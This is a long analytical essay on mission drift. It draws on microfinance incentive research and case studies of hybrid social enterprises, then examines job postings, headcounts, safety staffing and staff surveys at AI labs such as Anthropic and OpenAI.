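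This problem differs from selective exit. Doering and Wry's loan officers left because of the work they had, regardless of their motives for doing it. If safety testing at a lab were more tedious and frustrating than product work, people could leave it for the same reason, and their departures would be weak evidence of how much they cared about safety.

### What a bonus rewards

Lenders often pay loan officers large bonuses because nobody can watch them in the field. At BancoSol, a Bolivian microfinance bank, many officers doubled their basic salary with bonuses in 2006. A drawback of paying commission on the amount lent is that it encourages officers to favor larger loans. At 1 percent, an officer earns $1 on a $100 loan and $5 on a $500 loan, for a similar number of visits.

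A bonus for repayment can still cause mission drift, although it sounds safer because a lender that doesn't get its money back can't lend it to anyone else. *Designing credit agent incentives to prevent mission drift in pro-poor microfinance institutions* (Aubert, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2009) explains why. Loan officers need some reward for the work of finding out who is likely to repay. A purely commercial lender can base that reward on repayment without undermining its goals, because it wants whichever clients repay best. But if richer clients repay more reliably, the same reward gives officers at a lender that wants to reach the poor a reason to favor richer clients.

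Suppose that 97 percent of better-off clients repay and 90 percent of very poor ones do, and that the officer gets $10 for each loan repaid. A better-off client then earns the officer $9.70 on average, and a very poor one $9.00. An officer who can tell them apart will fill the list with better-off clients, even without disliking the poor or disobeying any instruction, so an excellent repayment record can be a sign that the officer has avoided the very poor. Cutting the bonus to $1 shrinks the difference to 7 cents, but it also removes most of the officer's reason to investigate any client. *Creating Incentives for Micro-Credit Agents to Lend to the Poor*, an earlier version of this work, concludes that such a lender may need a pay scheme that does not rise with the repayment rate.

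*Designing Staff Incentive Schemes to Balance Social and Financial Goals* (Grammling and Holtmann, 2006) describes a survey of 147 lenders, some of which said their staff bonuses had contributed to a shift toward wealthier or urban clients. The paper also describes PRIZMA, a nonprofit lender in Bosnia and Herzegovina that tried to avoid this by rewarding loan officers for the number of loans and clients, not the amount lent. Half of the maximum bonus depended on keeping late loans low. Officers said small loans were easier to make, so they did not seek wealthier clients.

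As an exception, some PRIZMA officers with more than 1.5 percent of their portfolio late said they preferred wealthier clients who would borrow more. PRIZMA paid officers nothing if they were above that limit. An officer with $2,000 late out of $100,000 is at 2 percent. Lending another $35,000 brings the figure just below 1.5 percent, even if the officer recovers none of the late money. That takes seven loans of $5,000, compared with 38 at PRIZMA's average loan size.

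PRIZMA also rewarded poverty outreach directly, which Grammling and Holtmann say is rare. One-sixth of each branch's score for an annual bonus depended on the share of new clients who were poor according to a seven-question scorecard. But staff said they did not work hard for this bonus, because it depended on the whole branch and on financial results they found hard to predict. The monthly bonus did change their behavior, but it did not depend on how poor clients were.

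BRAC, the large Bangladeshi organization whose Ugandan recruitment Deserranno studied, introduced a new bonus scheme in March 2006. Officers in its main loan program earned an extra 1 percent of basic salary for every 10 clients above a threshold, and another 1 percent for every 50,000 taka of loans above a separate threshold. An officer with 350 clients who persuaded each to borrow 1,000 taka more could earn an extra 7 percent without finding any new borrowers. Within about six months, staff reported that officers were encouraging clients to apply for the largest loan possible.

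After BRAC changed its incentive formula, the same loan officers seem to have started treating their clients differently. The clearest lesson of the microfinance evidence for the wider debate about drift is that incentives can move an organization's conduct away from its purpose even when the staff stay the same. The evidence for BRAC consists of staff reports rather than a controlled comparison, and some clients may have wanted larger loans. But the behavior began soon after the change and is what the theory predicts.

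Targets can also harm clients a lender still serves. Hulme and Maitrot (2014), in *Has Microfinance Lost its Moral Compass?*, argue that loan officers in South Asia are under enormous pressure to meet individual financial targets and routinely mistreat clients, especially poor women. Such a lender could continue to serve poor clients and keep its average loan small, and so pass every test of drift based on loan size.

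Bonuses only partly explain which clients a lender gets. Grammling and Holtmann think that the lender's products and branch locations matter more. An officer in a remote village who can offer only tiny loans will meet few wealthy borrowers. BRAC also ran separate programs for the very poorest. These had their own staff, who received no bonuses, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would recommend.

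### Checking the officer as well as the lender

Aubert and colleagues' remedy is to check which clients each officer has chosen. In the invented example, the lender could add $1 for each very poor client, making that client worth $10 to the officer, compared with $9.70 for a better-off one. But the officer fills in the forms, and a better-off client reported as very poor is worth $10.70. If a manager visits one client in ten and fines the officer $10 for each false report found, the expected fine of $1 cancels the gain from lying, and choosing very poor clients pays best.

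*Lending to Poor Borrowers and Incentives for Micro-credit Agents* (Aubert, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2002) drew on case studies of lenders in Uganda, Peru and Guatemala. Branch managers at these lenders assessed randomly chosen borrowers and compared the results with the loan officers' reports. The lenders also tried to hire people who valued helping the poor, but this was sometimes hard because the prospect of bribes from richer applicants could attract officers with other motives.

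Audits may cost too much, according to the 2009 paper. A lender may then do better to open branches in poor areas instead of judging individual clients' wealth. A short scorecard makes checks cheaper, provided that officers can't learn to fake the answers.

Donors worried about drift had already introduced audits of how poor a lender's clients were overall. Aubert and colleagues show that these audits aren't enough to get loan officers to choose poor clients, because a lender-wide average can't be used to reward or penalize a single officer. Donors can also worsen drift. *When Pro-Poor Microcredit Institutions Favor Richer Borrowers* models a funder and a lender that both want to help the poor and agree on how much should go to them. The funder can't see how hard the lender works to find good projects, so it has to offer incentives for that effort, and these may increase the share of loans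 that goes to wealthier borrowers.

An AI lab could have the same gap between checks on the organization and checks on its staff. An outside reviewer might confirm that the lab runs every safety test its policy requires, yet miss a team that gets clean results by choosing easy versions of the tests. Rerunning a random sample of each team's tests would be like visiting one borrower in ten, but probably harder to do well. A branch manager can see whether a client owns a vehicle, but a test that finds nothing may look the same whether or not the engineer searched carefully.

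## Case studies of hiring, training and promotion in social enterprises

Researchers follow a few social enterprises for years, interviewing staff and reading internal documents, to learn how managers argue over whom to hire. Loan records can show that a lender's clients have changed, but they don't record these arguments. Many of the case studies treat mission drift as something managers can resist through recruitment, training and promotion.

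### Two Bolivian lenders

The Bolivian lender BancoSol grew out of a charity called PRODEM and became a bank in 1992. The United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative (UNEP FI) describes it as the first regulated microfinance bank in the world. Another Bolivian lender, Caja Los Andes, also became commercial in the early 1990s. Both needed loan officers who could assess credit and work well with poor clients, but hardly anyone had both skills because the job was new. BancoSol's loan officers could double their salaries with bonuses.

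*Building sustainable hybrid organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compares how the two lenders dealt with this problem. BancoSol hired people with experience in either social work or finance and tried to unite them around a common purpose. *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* (Ruvinsky) describes politically radical social workers who had never expected to work in a bank, and bankers who had never imagined holding meetings in a crowded market.

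The two groups came into conflict. According to *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018), the former social workers emphasized giving poor entrepreneurs access to loans, while the former bankers emphasized repayment and interest. Suppose a market trader misses two payments after a child falls ill. A former social worker might want to reschedule the loan, while a former banker might worry that other clients will stop paying on time. Both concerns are reasonable, but each employee could easily conclude that the other misunderstands the bank's purpose.

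Los Andes hired university graduates with almost no work experience and trained them itself. These recruits, whom Battilana calls "blank slates", had no earlier profession to defend. Every unit did both social and commercial work, and the incentives rewarded the combined result. Smith and Besharov (2017), in *Bowing Before Dual Gods*, describe the training as teaching recruits to focus on operational performance. This gave the staff common ground, because people who disagree about whether a microfinance bank exists mainly to serve its clients or to make a profit can still agree that a loan officer should visit clients on schedule and keep accurate files.

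According to Battilana, Los Andes kept pursuing both goals. Battilana and Dorado conclude that a new kind of hybrid needs a common identity, and that hiring and training are crucial to creating one early on, although these practices can only partly reduce the tension.

It is harder to show that the quarrels at BancoSol hurt its clients or its finances. CGAP reported that by November 1996 the bank's interest income covered all its costs. BancoSol had $43.1 million outstanding in about 69,900 loans, an average of a little over $600. In *BancoSol*, Gonzalez-Vega, Schreiner and colleagues (1996) found that the average loan had grown since the charity became a bank, but they concluded that the bank had not drifted, because it still made small loans to very small businesses.

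BancoSol's performance had worsened by the middle of 2000. *Banco Solidario, S.A* (2005) attributes the decline to internal and external causes, including Bolivia's political and economic situation. Under Kurt Koenigsfest, the bank adopted a recovery strategy, and by 2004 it had the best rating of any institution in the Bolivian financial system. It now serves more than a million small entrepreneurs. The conflict among its staff may have harmed the bank, but it did not stop the bank from surviving and growing.

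### The price of hiring beginners

A lender that hires people with no experience has to pay to train them, take experienced officers away from clients to supervise them, and accept their mistakes while they learn.

Fast growth makes this harder. Suppose a company with 500 employees has each newcomer trained by someone who joined in an earlier year, and each trainer can take one newcomer a year. The company can double every year and reach 4,000 people in three years. But in the third year, only 500 of its 2,000 trainers will be original staff, and half will have joined just the year before. If those recent recruits misunderstood something, they will teach it wrong to others.

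Early training seems to have lasting effects. Lee and Battilana (2013), in *How the Zebra Got Its Stripes*, cite a study of managers who started their careers at Baxter, a fast-growing pharmaceutical company, and later founded their own companies, where they managed employees the way Baxter had managed them. Such habits help only if the employer's practices are good. A graduate whose first job is at a lender that has begun to avoid poor clients will learn to avoid them too, and has no earlier job to compare it with. A former social worker might be a more difficult colleague but would probably notice that the lender was avoiding poor clients.

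A focus on operations has a similar weakness, since a lender can achieve good repayment figures by avoiding the very poor. Its staff could therefore be well trained, friendly and in agreement with each other while lending less and less to the poor.

Some jobs are also unsuitable for beginners. A lender can fairly quickly teach a graduate to assess a market stall for a loan, but an AI lab that needs someone to lead the training of a large model has to choose from the few people who have done it before, and they bring habits from their previous employers.

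### Separate teams that have to agree

French work integration enterprises take almost the opposite approach to Los Andes. They hire long-term unemployed people, train them for regular jobs, and sell what they produce. Social workers help these employees with problems such as poor health and housing, while production supervisors are responsible for output and quality.

*Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana, Sengul and colleagues, 2015) examines how social imprinting, the founders' early emphasis on the social mission, affected these enterprises. Battilana's 2014 summary of the study lists social imprinting and economic productivity as two important drivers of social performance. But enterprises with stronger social imprinting tended to be less productive, which could offset some of the imprinting's benefit to social performance.

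Suppose a stronger social emphasis directly helps five more workers out of 100 find regular jobs but reduces sales by $60,000. If every $20,000 of sales pays for support that helps one more worker find a job, the lost sales offset three of those five successes, leaving a net gain of two workers.

Staff at these enterprises often disagree about how workers should spend their time. Time on the production line earns revenue and builds technical skills, while time with a social worker may help someone find housing or write a CV. Battilana reports that some social workers and commercial staff opposed each other so strongly that they risked paralyzing their organizations.

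Battilana and colleagues found that one effective solution was to keep the social and commercial staff in separate groups but create "spaces of negotiation", where they met to discuss trade-offs between the two kinds of work. The enterprises that sustained strong social and financial results held such meetings, and their staff kept talking until they agreed.

The division of labor may explain why two professions could cooperate at the French enterprises but not at BancoSol. A former banker and a former social worker at BancoSol had the same job, so each could see the other as doing it wrong. At the French enterprises, each profession had its own work and needed the other's agreement only where their tasks competed. The meetings presumably also depended on a balance of power, since a production supervisor who could ignore the outcome would have little reason to compromise. But this part of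 the study compares cases, and staff at some enterprises may have been more willing to meet because they already respected each other.

Hybrids also have to choose which practices to copy from charities and which from businesses. Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos studied this choice in the same French sector in a 2013 article. According to Smith and Besharov's summary of the article, the enterprises "selectively couple" elements of the two, meaning that they combine some practices from each.

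Pache and Santos (2010), in *Inside the hybrid organization*, found that an enterprise's origins influenced which practices it chose. Enterprises from the commercial sector adopted mostly social practices because they lacked legitimacy in a field devoted to social work, and following its customs helped them gain acceptance. A hybrid's practices may therefore reflect whom it needs to reassure more than what its staff believe. But practices adopted for show can still have real effects, especially if outsiders would notice their removal.

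### Leaders and rules at Digital Divide Data

Smith and Besharov followed Digital Divide Data, an enterprise that recruited leaders from both business and social work and managed their disagreements. Jeremy Hockenstein, a former management consultant, founded it in Cambodia with four friends in 2001. The nonprofit sold data entry services and employed people who would otherwise have struggled to find decent work, including orphans, people with disabilities and women rescued from sex trafficking. It also gave them scholarships and helped them move on to better jobs. Smith and Besharov conducted 34 interviews, observed board meetings and collected more than 3,000 documents from the enterprise's first ten years.

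The founders wanted to hire the best talent in Cambodia as well as people in great need, but few candidates met both criteria. Early applicants typed about eight words a minute, and one manager spent many late nights redoing their work. The human resources manager, who was responsible for the social mission, gave priority to the most disadvantaged and said, "We don't care about their skills or experience."

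By 2004 this policy was endangering the business. The general manager in Phnom Penh complained that recruits from one training program had reduced income by 7 percent. In October a new board member with financial experience calculated that the organization would run out of money in less than three months. The following March, after a four-hour discussion, the leaders agreed that their primary goal was a sustainable business that created opportunities for disadvantaged people.

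Digital Divide Data ended its practice of hiring people from particular groups regardless of their skills, a change that on its own could reasonably be called mission drift. But in 2007 it began recruiting through a nonprofit that gave aptitude tests to school students across Cambodia and assessed their poverty, asking how many sheep and goats their families kept and whether they owned a television. This let the enterprise hire people who were both very poor and very able.

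Smith and Besharov give much of the credit to the rules, expert leaders and outside relationships that protected each mission, which they call guardrails. From 2005 the leaders set separate goals and produced separate financial statements for social and business activities. They later appointed a full-time director for the social mission. They also continued to recruit managers and board members with business experience, where they had been weak.

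Digital Divide Data's guardrails protected both its business and its social goals. In 2004, business experts warned about its finances. In 2006, the regional manager and a general manager who had once been a data entry operator told the board that supervisors were catching staff in mistakes and blaming them instead of helping them learn, and the organization changed its personnel policies. Two years later, a planned review of its goals found that the business was doing well but had made little progress in spreading its model, and the board called for more attention to social impact.

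Varendh-Mansson and colleagues argued, without data, that groups with different goals can stop each other from taking over. Digital Divide Data is a real example, although its leaders, who argued hard for either the social or the commercial mission, accepted that the organization needed both. People who valued only one left. In 2005, it asked the general manager in Phnom Penh to resign because he repeatedly put efficiency ahead of operators' development. Smith and Besharov link this pattern to Schneider's cycle, in which organizations attract, select and keep similar people. These departures therefore helped to preserve the dual mission, whereas selective exit would have weakened it.

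Over the decade, the swings between the two missions became shorter and less extreme. By 2015 Digital Divide Data had more than $11 million in revenue and over 1,200 employees, and 900 people had graduated to better jobs. That year it hired a former corporate executive as president to expand the business. When the new president asked, "What are my guardrails?", the leaders wrote down the limits the social mission imposed and created two senior posts to counterbalance the president's commercial focus.

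### Whom to promote

Besley and Ghatak suggested that promoting insiders might help protect a mission. For Digital Divide Data, promoting them was also part of the mission, because its leaders wanted Cambodians and Laotians to gain management experience. But it had few qualified candidates. A board document from 2006 warned of "shallow management in every area". In 2007 the enterprise started a short business course for middle managers, yet two years later the board still wanted to recruit an experienced chief operating officer from outside. Hockenstein resisted, arguing that developing the staff was central to the social mission.

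Other hybrids try to promote people who care about both goals. Battilana describes a study by Besharov of an American natural foods chain, where some frontline workers mainly valued its social aims and others mainly valued commercial success. Managers who valued both helped calm conflicts between the two groups and encouraged workers to attend voluntary training about the social aims. The chain favored such managers when choosing who would run departments and stores.

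Battilana also studied a large European cooperative bank that spent several years training senior managers in its dual aims and considered their commitment to those aims when deciding promotions. One candidate for promotion said that many brilliant people had failed there because they "did not embrace our values enough".

A company that promotes people for their values gives ambitious employees a reason to fake them, and a manager who wants a promotion has years to learn what to say. Past decisions are better evidence than statements, particularly decisions that went against the manager's own interests. For example, a lender could check whether a branch manager kept serving a poor district when serving a richer one would have earned the manager a larger bonus.

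### Professional managers and drift

As nonprofits grow, many hire paid managers with formal credentials and adopt routines such as strategic planning and program evaluation. Hokyu Hwang and Walter Powell (2009) studied this process, called professionalization, among nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Battilana cites their work and lists professionalization as one reason some entrepreneurs now start social enterprises rather than traditional charities.

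Organizations have good reason to worry that professional managers will change their priorities. American hospitals that became for-profit put business graduates on their boards and cut unprofitable services. Smith and Besharov recount an earlier study of the Atlanta Symphony Orchestra, where musicians saw the orchestra as an artistic institution and administrators as an economic one. Their conflict was especially difficult during salary negotiations.

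But professional management can also protect a social mission. Without someone who could read its accounts properly, Digital Divide Data might have gone bankrupt, and its disadvantaged workers would have lost their jobs and scholarships. Its 2008 review, an ordinary management routine, uncovered a social shortfall that the financial results would not have revealed. Setting social targets also helps, because an organization that has none can abandon its purpose without anyone having to report a failure.

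These routines work best for things that are easy to count. Digital Divide Data could track how many people it hired from each disadvantaged group and what they earned later. It would be much harder to set a target for how carefully an engineer looks for a rare and dangerous fault, so rewarding staff for meeting targets would bring back the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

Professional experience also influences what people value, but doesn't determine it. Lee and Battilana studied more than 700 founders of social ventures and found that people with some experience in for-profit companies were more likely to combine a social mission with commercial activity. The effect was strongest early in a business career and diminished with longer experience. They had predicted that it would diminish because people who spend many years in business may come to apply its methods automatically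 and see them as incompatible with social work. A hybrid might therefore find it easier to integrate a manager with a few years in business than one with a few decades. But the study examined the kind of venture people founded, which is only indirect evidence of how they would behave as employees.

### What a few surviving organizations can show

A detailed case study can trace how a decision came about, which a statistical study of a thousand enterprises would probably miss. Smith and Besharov had board minutes, emails and diary entries written at the time, so they did not have to rely on what leaders remembered years later. They could see that the review came before the renewed focus on social impact, and that board members used its findings to argue for the change.

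It is much harder to establish what would have happened under different policies. BancoSol and Los Andes had their own histories, so they surely differed in more than hiring. Even if hiring had no effect and each lender had a 50 percent chance of serious staff conflict, there would be a one in four chance of conflict at BancoSol and none at Los Andes. In *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations*, Pinz (2024) compared 14 nonprofit lenders in Peru and Bolivia and emphasized the role of organizational culture. The larger sample is useful, but culture and hiring influence each other, and 14 lenders are too few to separate their effects.

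The choice of cases is another problem. Smith and Besharov picked Digital Divide Data because it was unusually successful, and one of them was a friend of its founder. They acknowledge that many hybrids waver between success and failure or drift toward one mission. Suppose 60 of 100 social enterprises set up guardrails, and half fail whether or not they have them. A researcher who visits only the 50 survivors will find guardrails at 30 of them and may conclude that guardrails helped. To see that guardrails made no difference, the researcher would also need to study the 50 failures, 30 of which had them.

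Some failures are documented. The *Corposol/Finansol Case Study* (2001) builds on an earlier paper about the rise and fall of a microfinance organization that struggled to manage its growth. But researchers who study famous collapses also select their cases by outcome. It is better to start following organizations before anyone knows which will survive. Gibson (2013), in *Research finds rising numbers of 'hybrid organizations' across sectors*, reports that Battilana's team gathered information on 3,500 applicants to Echoing Green, an American fellowship program for social entrepreneurs.

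Research on early-stage ventures suggests that many hybrids never hire employees. A 2014 study by Matthew Lee, described by Battilana, found that new social ventures with commercial activities were less likely than others to obtain outside funding, register as legal entities or hire employees. The hybrids that researchers can visit ten years later are therefore a small and probably unusual group.

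Digital Divide Data was small, with about 500 operators in 2010, and Hockenstein was still running it when Smith and Besharov wrote their paper. They caution that formal procedures and long-serving leaders may make it harder for larger and older hybrids to keep adjusting. Digital Divide Data's leaders also had less to gain personally from drift than many executives do, because it was a nonprofit.

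## Job postings, headcounts and staff surveys at AI labs

Smith and Besharov could watch Digital Divide Data's leaders argue about hiring. Outsiders have no such access to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they must infer the labs' hiring from careers pages, press reports, résumés and what the companies choose to publish. This became easier in October 2026, when Anthropic released its share prospectus and two studies of its staff. OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential, so most of the detailed figures describe Anthropic.

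### What the labs advertise

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) categorizes the jobs that leading labs had open in early March 2026 and compares them with those open a year earlier. Denain and Hutcheson did the analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Their go-to-market category covers sales and related work, including technical jobs that help customers use AI.

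| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Customer adoption jobs only, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Customer adoption jobs only, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Go-to-market had become the largest category at both labs. Jobs helping customers adopt AI accounted for six of the ten points of growth at OpenAI and six of the fourteen at Anthropic, where other commercial jobs accounted for more than half of the rise.

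Jobs helping customers adopt AI are ambiguous evidence of mission drift. Forward deployed engineers, who build AI systems inside customers' companies, are clearly commercial staff, but they also see models fail in real use and may notice problems before the lab's own testers do. Whether they report those problems probably depends on what the lab rewards.

Nearly half of each lab's open sales jobs were outside the United States. A new salesperson in Tokyo will probably see little of the safety researchers in San Francisco and so have fewer chances to pick up their habits. Google DeepMind's postings are almost no guide to its sales effort, because Google's existing sales staff sell its Gemini models. DeepMind would therefore look more devoted to research than OpenAI even if both were under the same pressure to earn money.

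The March figures are now nine months old. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of both labs' postings, updated on November 25, 2026, which should let others repeat the count if they use the same categories. A vendor's tally from June 2026, Chime's *Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring GTM roles*, put sales at about a fifth of open jobs at each lab. Epoch's March shares were much higher, but they included adoption jobs. Without those, commercial jobs made up 20 percent of postings at Anthropic and 11 percent at OpenAI. The two Anthropic counts may therefore agree. At OpenAI, either hiring changed or Chime defined sales differently.

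### From postings to people

A job posting advertises a role that a company wants to fill. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet.

Job postings overrepresent roles that take longer to fill. Suppose a lab hires 40 salespeople and 20 researchers a month, and sales jobs stay open for one month while research jobs stay open for three. On any given day, its careers page will list 40 sales jobs and 60 research jobs, although two-thirds of the people it hires are salespeople. Postings can also undercount researchers, since a lab that recruits famous researchers through personal contacts may never advertise those jobs.

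Even a perfect record of hiring would exaggerate how much a lab's workforce has changed. If 15 percent of a lab's 3,000 employees work in sales, and 31 percent of its next 1,000 hires do, the share of employees in sales rises only to 19 percent.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is based on the company's internal data. According to the full report, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), Anthropic tripled in size in a year and hired faster in sales, finance and recruiting than in technical work. The technical share of its staff fell from 61 to 56 percent.

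If both changes cover the same period, for every 100 employees at the start, 61 of them technical, Anthropic had 300 at the end, 168 of them technical. The technical staff grew to 2.75 times its original size and the rest of the staff to about 3.4 times. About 54 percent of the people Anthropic added, net of departures, were technical. This shift is much smaller than the one in the job postings, but the two sets of categories may not match. Anthropic might count a forward deployed engineer as technical, while Epoch counts the same person as go-to-market.

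### How many people, and how new they are

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Press counts can be badly out of date. Three weeks later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, gave the total as "more than 3,500". Using 3,500 instead of 5,300 to calculate the share of employees who work on safety would make that share about 50% too high.

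Denain and Hutcheson found 21 openings at OpenAI for work on its custom chips and put them at 3 percent of the company's listings, which implies that OpenAI was advertising roughly 700 jobs in March.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Growth alone is enough to explain such a short tenure. A company that triples in a year has hired at least two-thirds of its staff within that year. If it grows at a constant percentage rate and nobody quits, it was half its present size 7.6 months ago, so the median tenure is 7.6 months.

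The dilution arithmetic therefore applies fully to Anthropic, and the motives of the people it hired in 2026 now matter more than those of the people it started with. But headcount has grown much more slowly than the business. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that Anthropic earns two to four times as much revenue per employee as Google did in 2003 or Meta in 2009, when those companies were the same age. Selling a product that does some of the selling and coding may let a lab commercialize with fewer hires, and so with less dilution.

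### Who counts as safety staff

In the March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and called this a rough estimate. A large airliner carries perhaps 300 to 400 passengers. Olson also likened the labs' investment in safety roles to a rounding error next to what they spend on making models more powerful.

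Anthropic told reporters that it employs "hundreds" of people dedicated to safety, according to Axios' *Help wanted*. "Hundreds" covers a wide range, since 200 people would be about 4 percent of 5,300 employees and 900 would be 17 percent.

The two estimates may cover different jobs, so they don't necessarily conflict. The figures below are for an invented lab with 5,000 employees, and each row counts everyone in the row above plus one more group.

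| Who counts | People | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who study how to make models behave as intended | 100 | 2% |
| Adding staff who test models for dangerous abilities | 200 | 4% |
| Adding analysts who stop customers from misusing models | 450 | 9% |
| Adding engineers who protect the models from theft | 700 | 14% |

The lab could truthfully publish any of these totals. A critic would tend to choose the first and a press office the last.

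Axios found 32 openings at Anthropic for people who prevent misuse, in fields ranging from financial scams and cybercrime to explosives and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says such experts also test models before release. But a lab with ten times as many customers has far more fraud to block, so its misuse team may grow only because the business is growing. The team's size would therefore be weak evidence of whether managers would postpone a profitable launch.

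Job titles do not help much either. Anthropic's *Join the team*, an earlier careers page, told applicants that research and engineering hires all share one title, Member of Technical Staff. Staff also change departments. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic employees with at least a year's service were 50 percent more likely to do so in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. In one case, a product design team that used to write short text for the company's website handed that work to AI and began writing prompts and tests for Claude. Depending on what those tests measure, the team may have moved from product work to safety work without hiring anyone.

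### Counting publications instead

Some outsiders have tried to measure the labs' safety work from their publications. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, who suggests that the product side of Anthropic may have become more vocal.

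Readers raised objections that seem to me to be serious enough to set the trend aside.

One person pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website that Finke's program did not read, and Finke agreed to redo the analysis. The omission could easily produce a false decline in the share of posts about safety. With about 17 posts a year, 8 of them on safety, the share is 47 percent. Adding ten missing safety posts would raise it to 67 percent.

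Another reader objected that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of published research is a poor measure of how staff spend their time. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share without reducing the number of people working on safety. Finke acknowledges that the method gives a short blog post the same weight as a year's work by a large team.

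### Fewer juniors and more judgment

Wilmers and colleagues studied how AI was changing work at Anthropic. They used employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, a staff survey and 17 interviews, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of all technical staff.

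These figures are shares of a fast-growing total. If technical staff grew 2.75 times, as the earlier calculation suggests, the number of junior technical staff rose by about 80 percent.

The evidence fits AI better than commercialization as an explanation for the preference for experienced hires, though a lab that was becoming more commercial might well prefer people who can serve demanding customers from their first week. In non-technical departments, where much of the commercial hiring took place, juniors remained about a quarter of both hires and staff. Talk of needing fewer junior engineers began in January 2026 in the teams that used Claude most. In Anthropic's April survey of its managers, roughly one in three in machine learning and one in five in software said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

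In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". A senior researcher who once needed a team to run experiments can now hand much of that work to Claude.

Anthropic attributes the junior decline to a product it sells, and it published the study shortly before its share sale. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the report's motives and framing. Anthropic released no raw data, so nobody else can test whether rising pay or the lab's growing fame would explain the decline equally well.

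Whatever the cause, the change may affect how new staff absorb the lab's habits. Los Andes hired beginners because they had no earlier profession to defend. Anthropic is shifting toward experienced engineers, who bring the customs of their previous employers, good or bad, and may find it easier to contradict a manager than someone in a first job would.

Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise. Wilmers and colleagues found this by using an automated classifier to count the abilities mentioned in interviewers' scorecards for several thousand people hired since 2024. "Judgment" on a scorecard doesn't necessarily indicate caution, since a manager could use the word to praise an engineer for stopping a doubtful release or for knowing which checks to skip.

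Some findings bear more directly on safety culture. By August, employee-directed Claude agents were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they presumably leave much of it unread. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one employee described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible". One remark doesn't show how common the feeling is, but people who feel that way will find it harder to stop and look into an odd test result.

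The evidence on code is somewhat reassuring. Park's summary reports that staff deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is a reasonable check on everyday quality, but it would probably miss a rare and dangerous fault that nobody had noticed yet.

### What staff expect of AI

The other October study, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), compared the beliefs of Anthropic's staff and American adults by asking both groups mostly the same questions. The survey took place in August 2026 and covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

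Ninety-one percent of staff expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, while 5 percent of American workers thought the same about their own work. When Sacher and colleagues fed the answers into an economic model, the median employee's beliefs implied growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4 percent.

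The two groups reasoned similarly about jobs. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ mainly in how capable they expect AI to become.

None of this measures commitment to the mission or willingness to delay a release. Two engineers could both tell the survey that they expect AI to make Nobel-level discoveries within four years, yet disagree about how quickly to release a system. One might want much more testing because a powerful system could do more damage, while the other might want to hurry because each month of delay postpones a cure.

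The results suggest that Anthropic's staff hold distinctive beliefs even after very fast growth. They may have held these beliefs before they applied, or acquired them from colleagues and from using Claude all day. Comparing recent hires with veterans, and salespeople with researchers, would help to distinguish these explanations. Only about a quarter of the company responded, and people with strong views about AI may have been more willing to take part.

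For an earlier study, described in Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and interviewed 53 people, but that study too was about how AI changes work. The company may have more relevant unpublished data. It has advertised for a *People Research Scientist* to study employee experience, the effectiveness of managers and "organizational health". If that work includes asking staff whether they feel able to raise concerns, repeating the question every year would produce some of the best possible evidence on safety culture.

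### Pay and the culture interview

Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the cost at more than $100,000 per employee per month. The figures are consistent. With 5,300 employees, the total would come to about $99,000 per person per month, and the company had fewer employees than that at the time. With an average of 4,000, it would be about $131,000.

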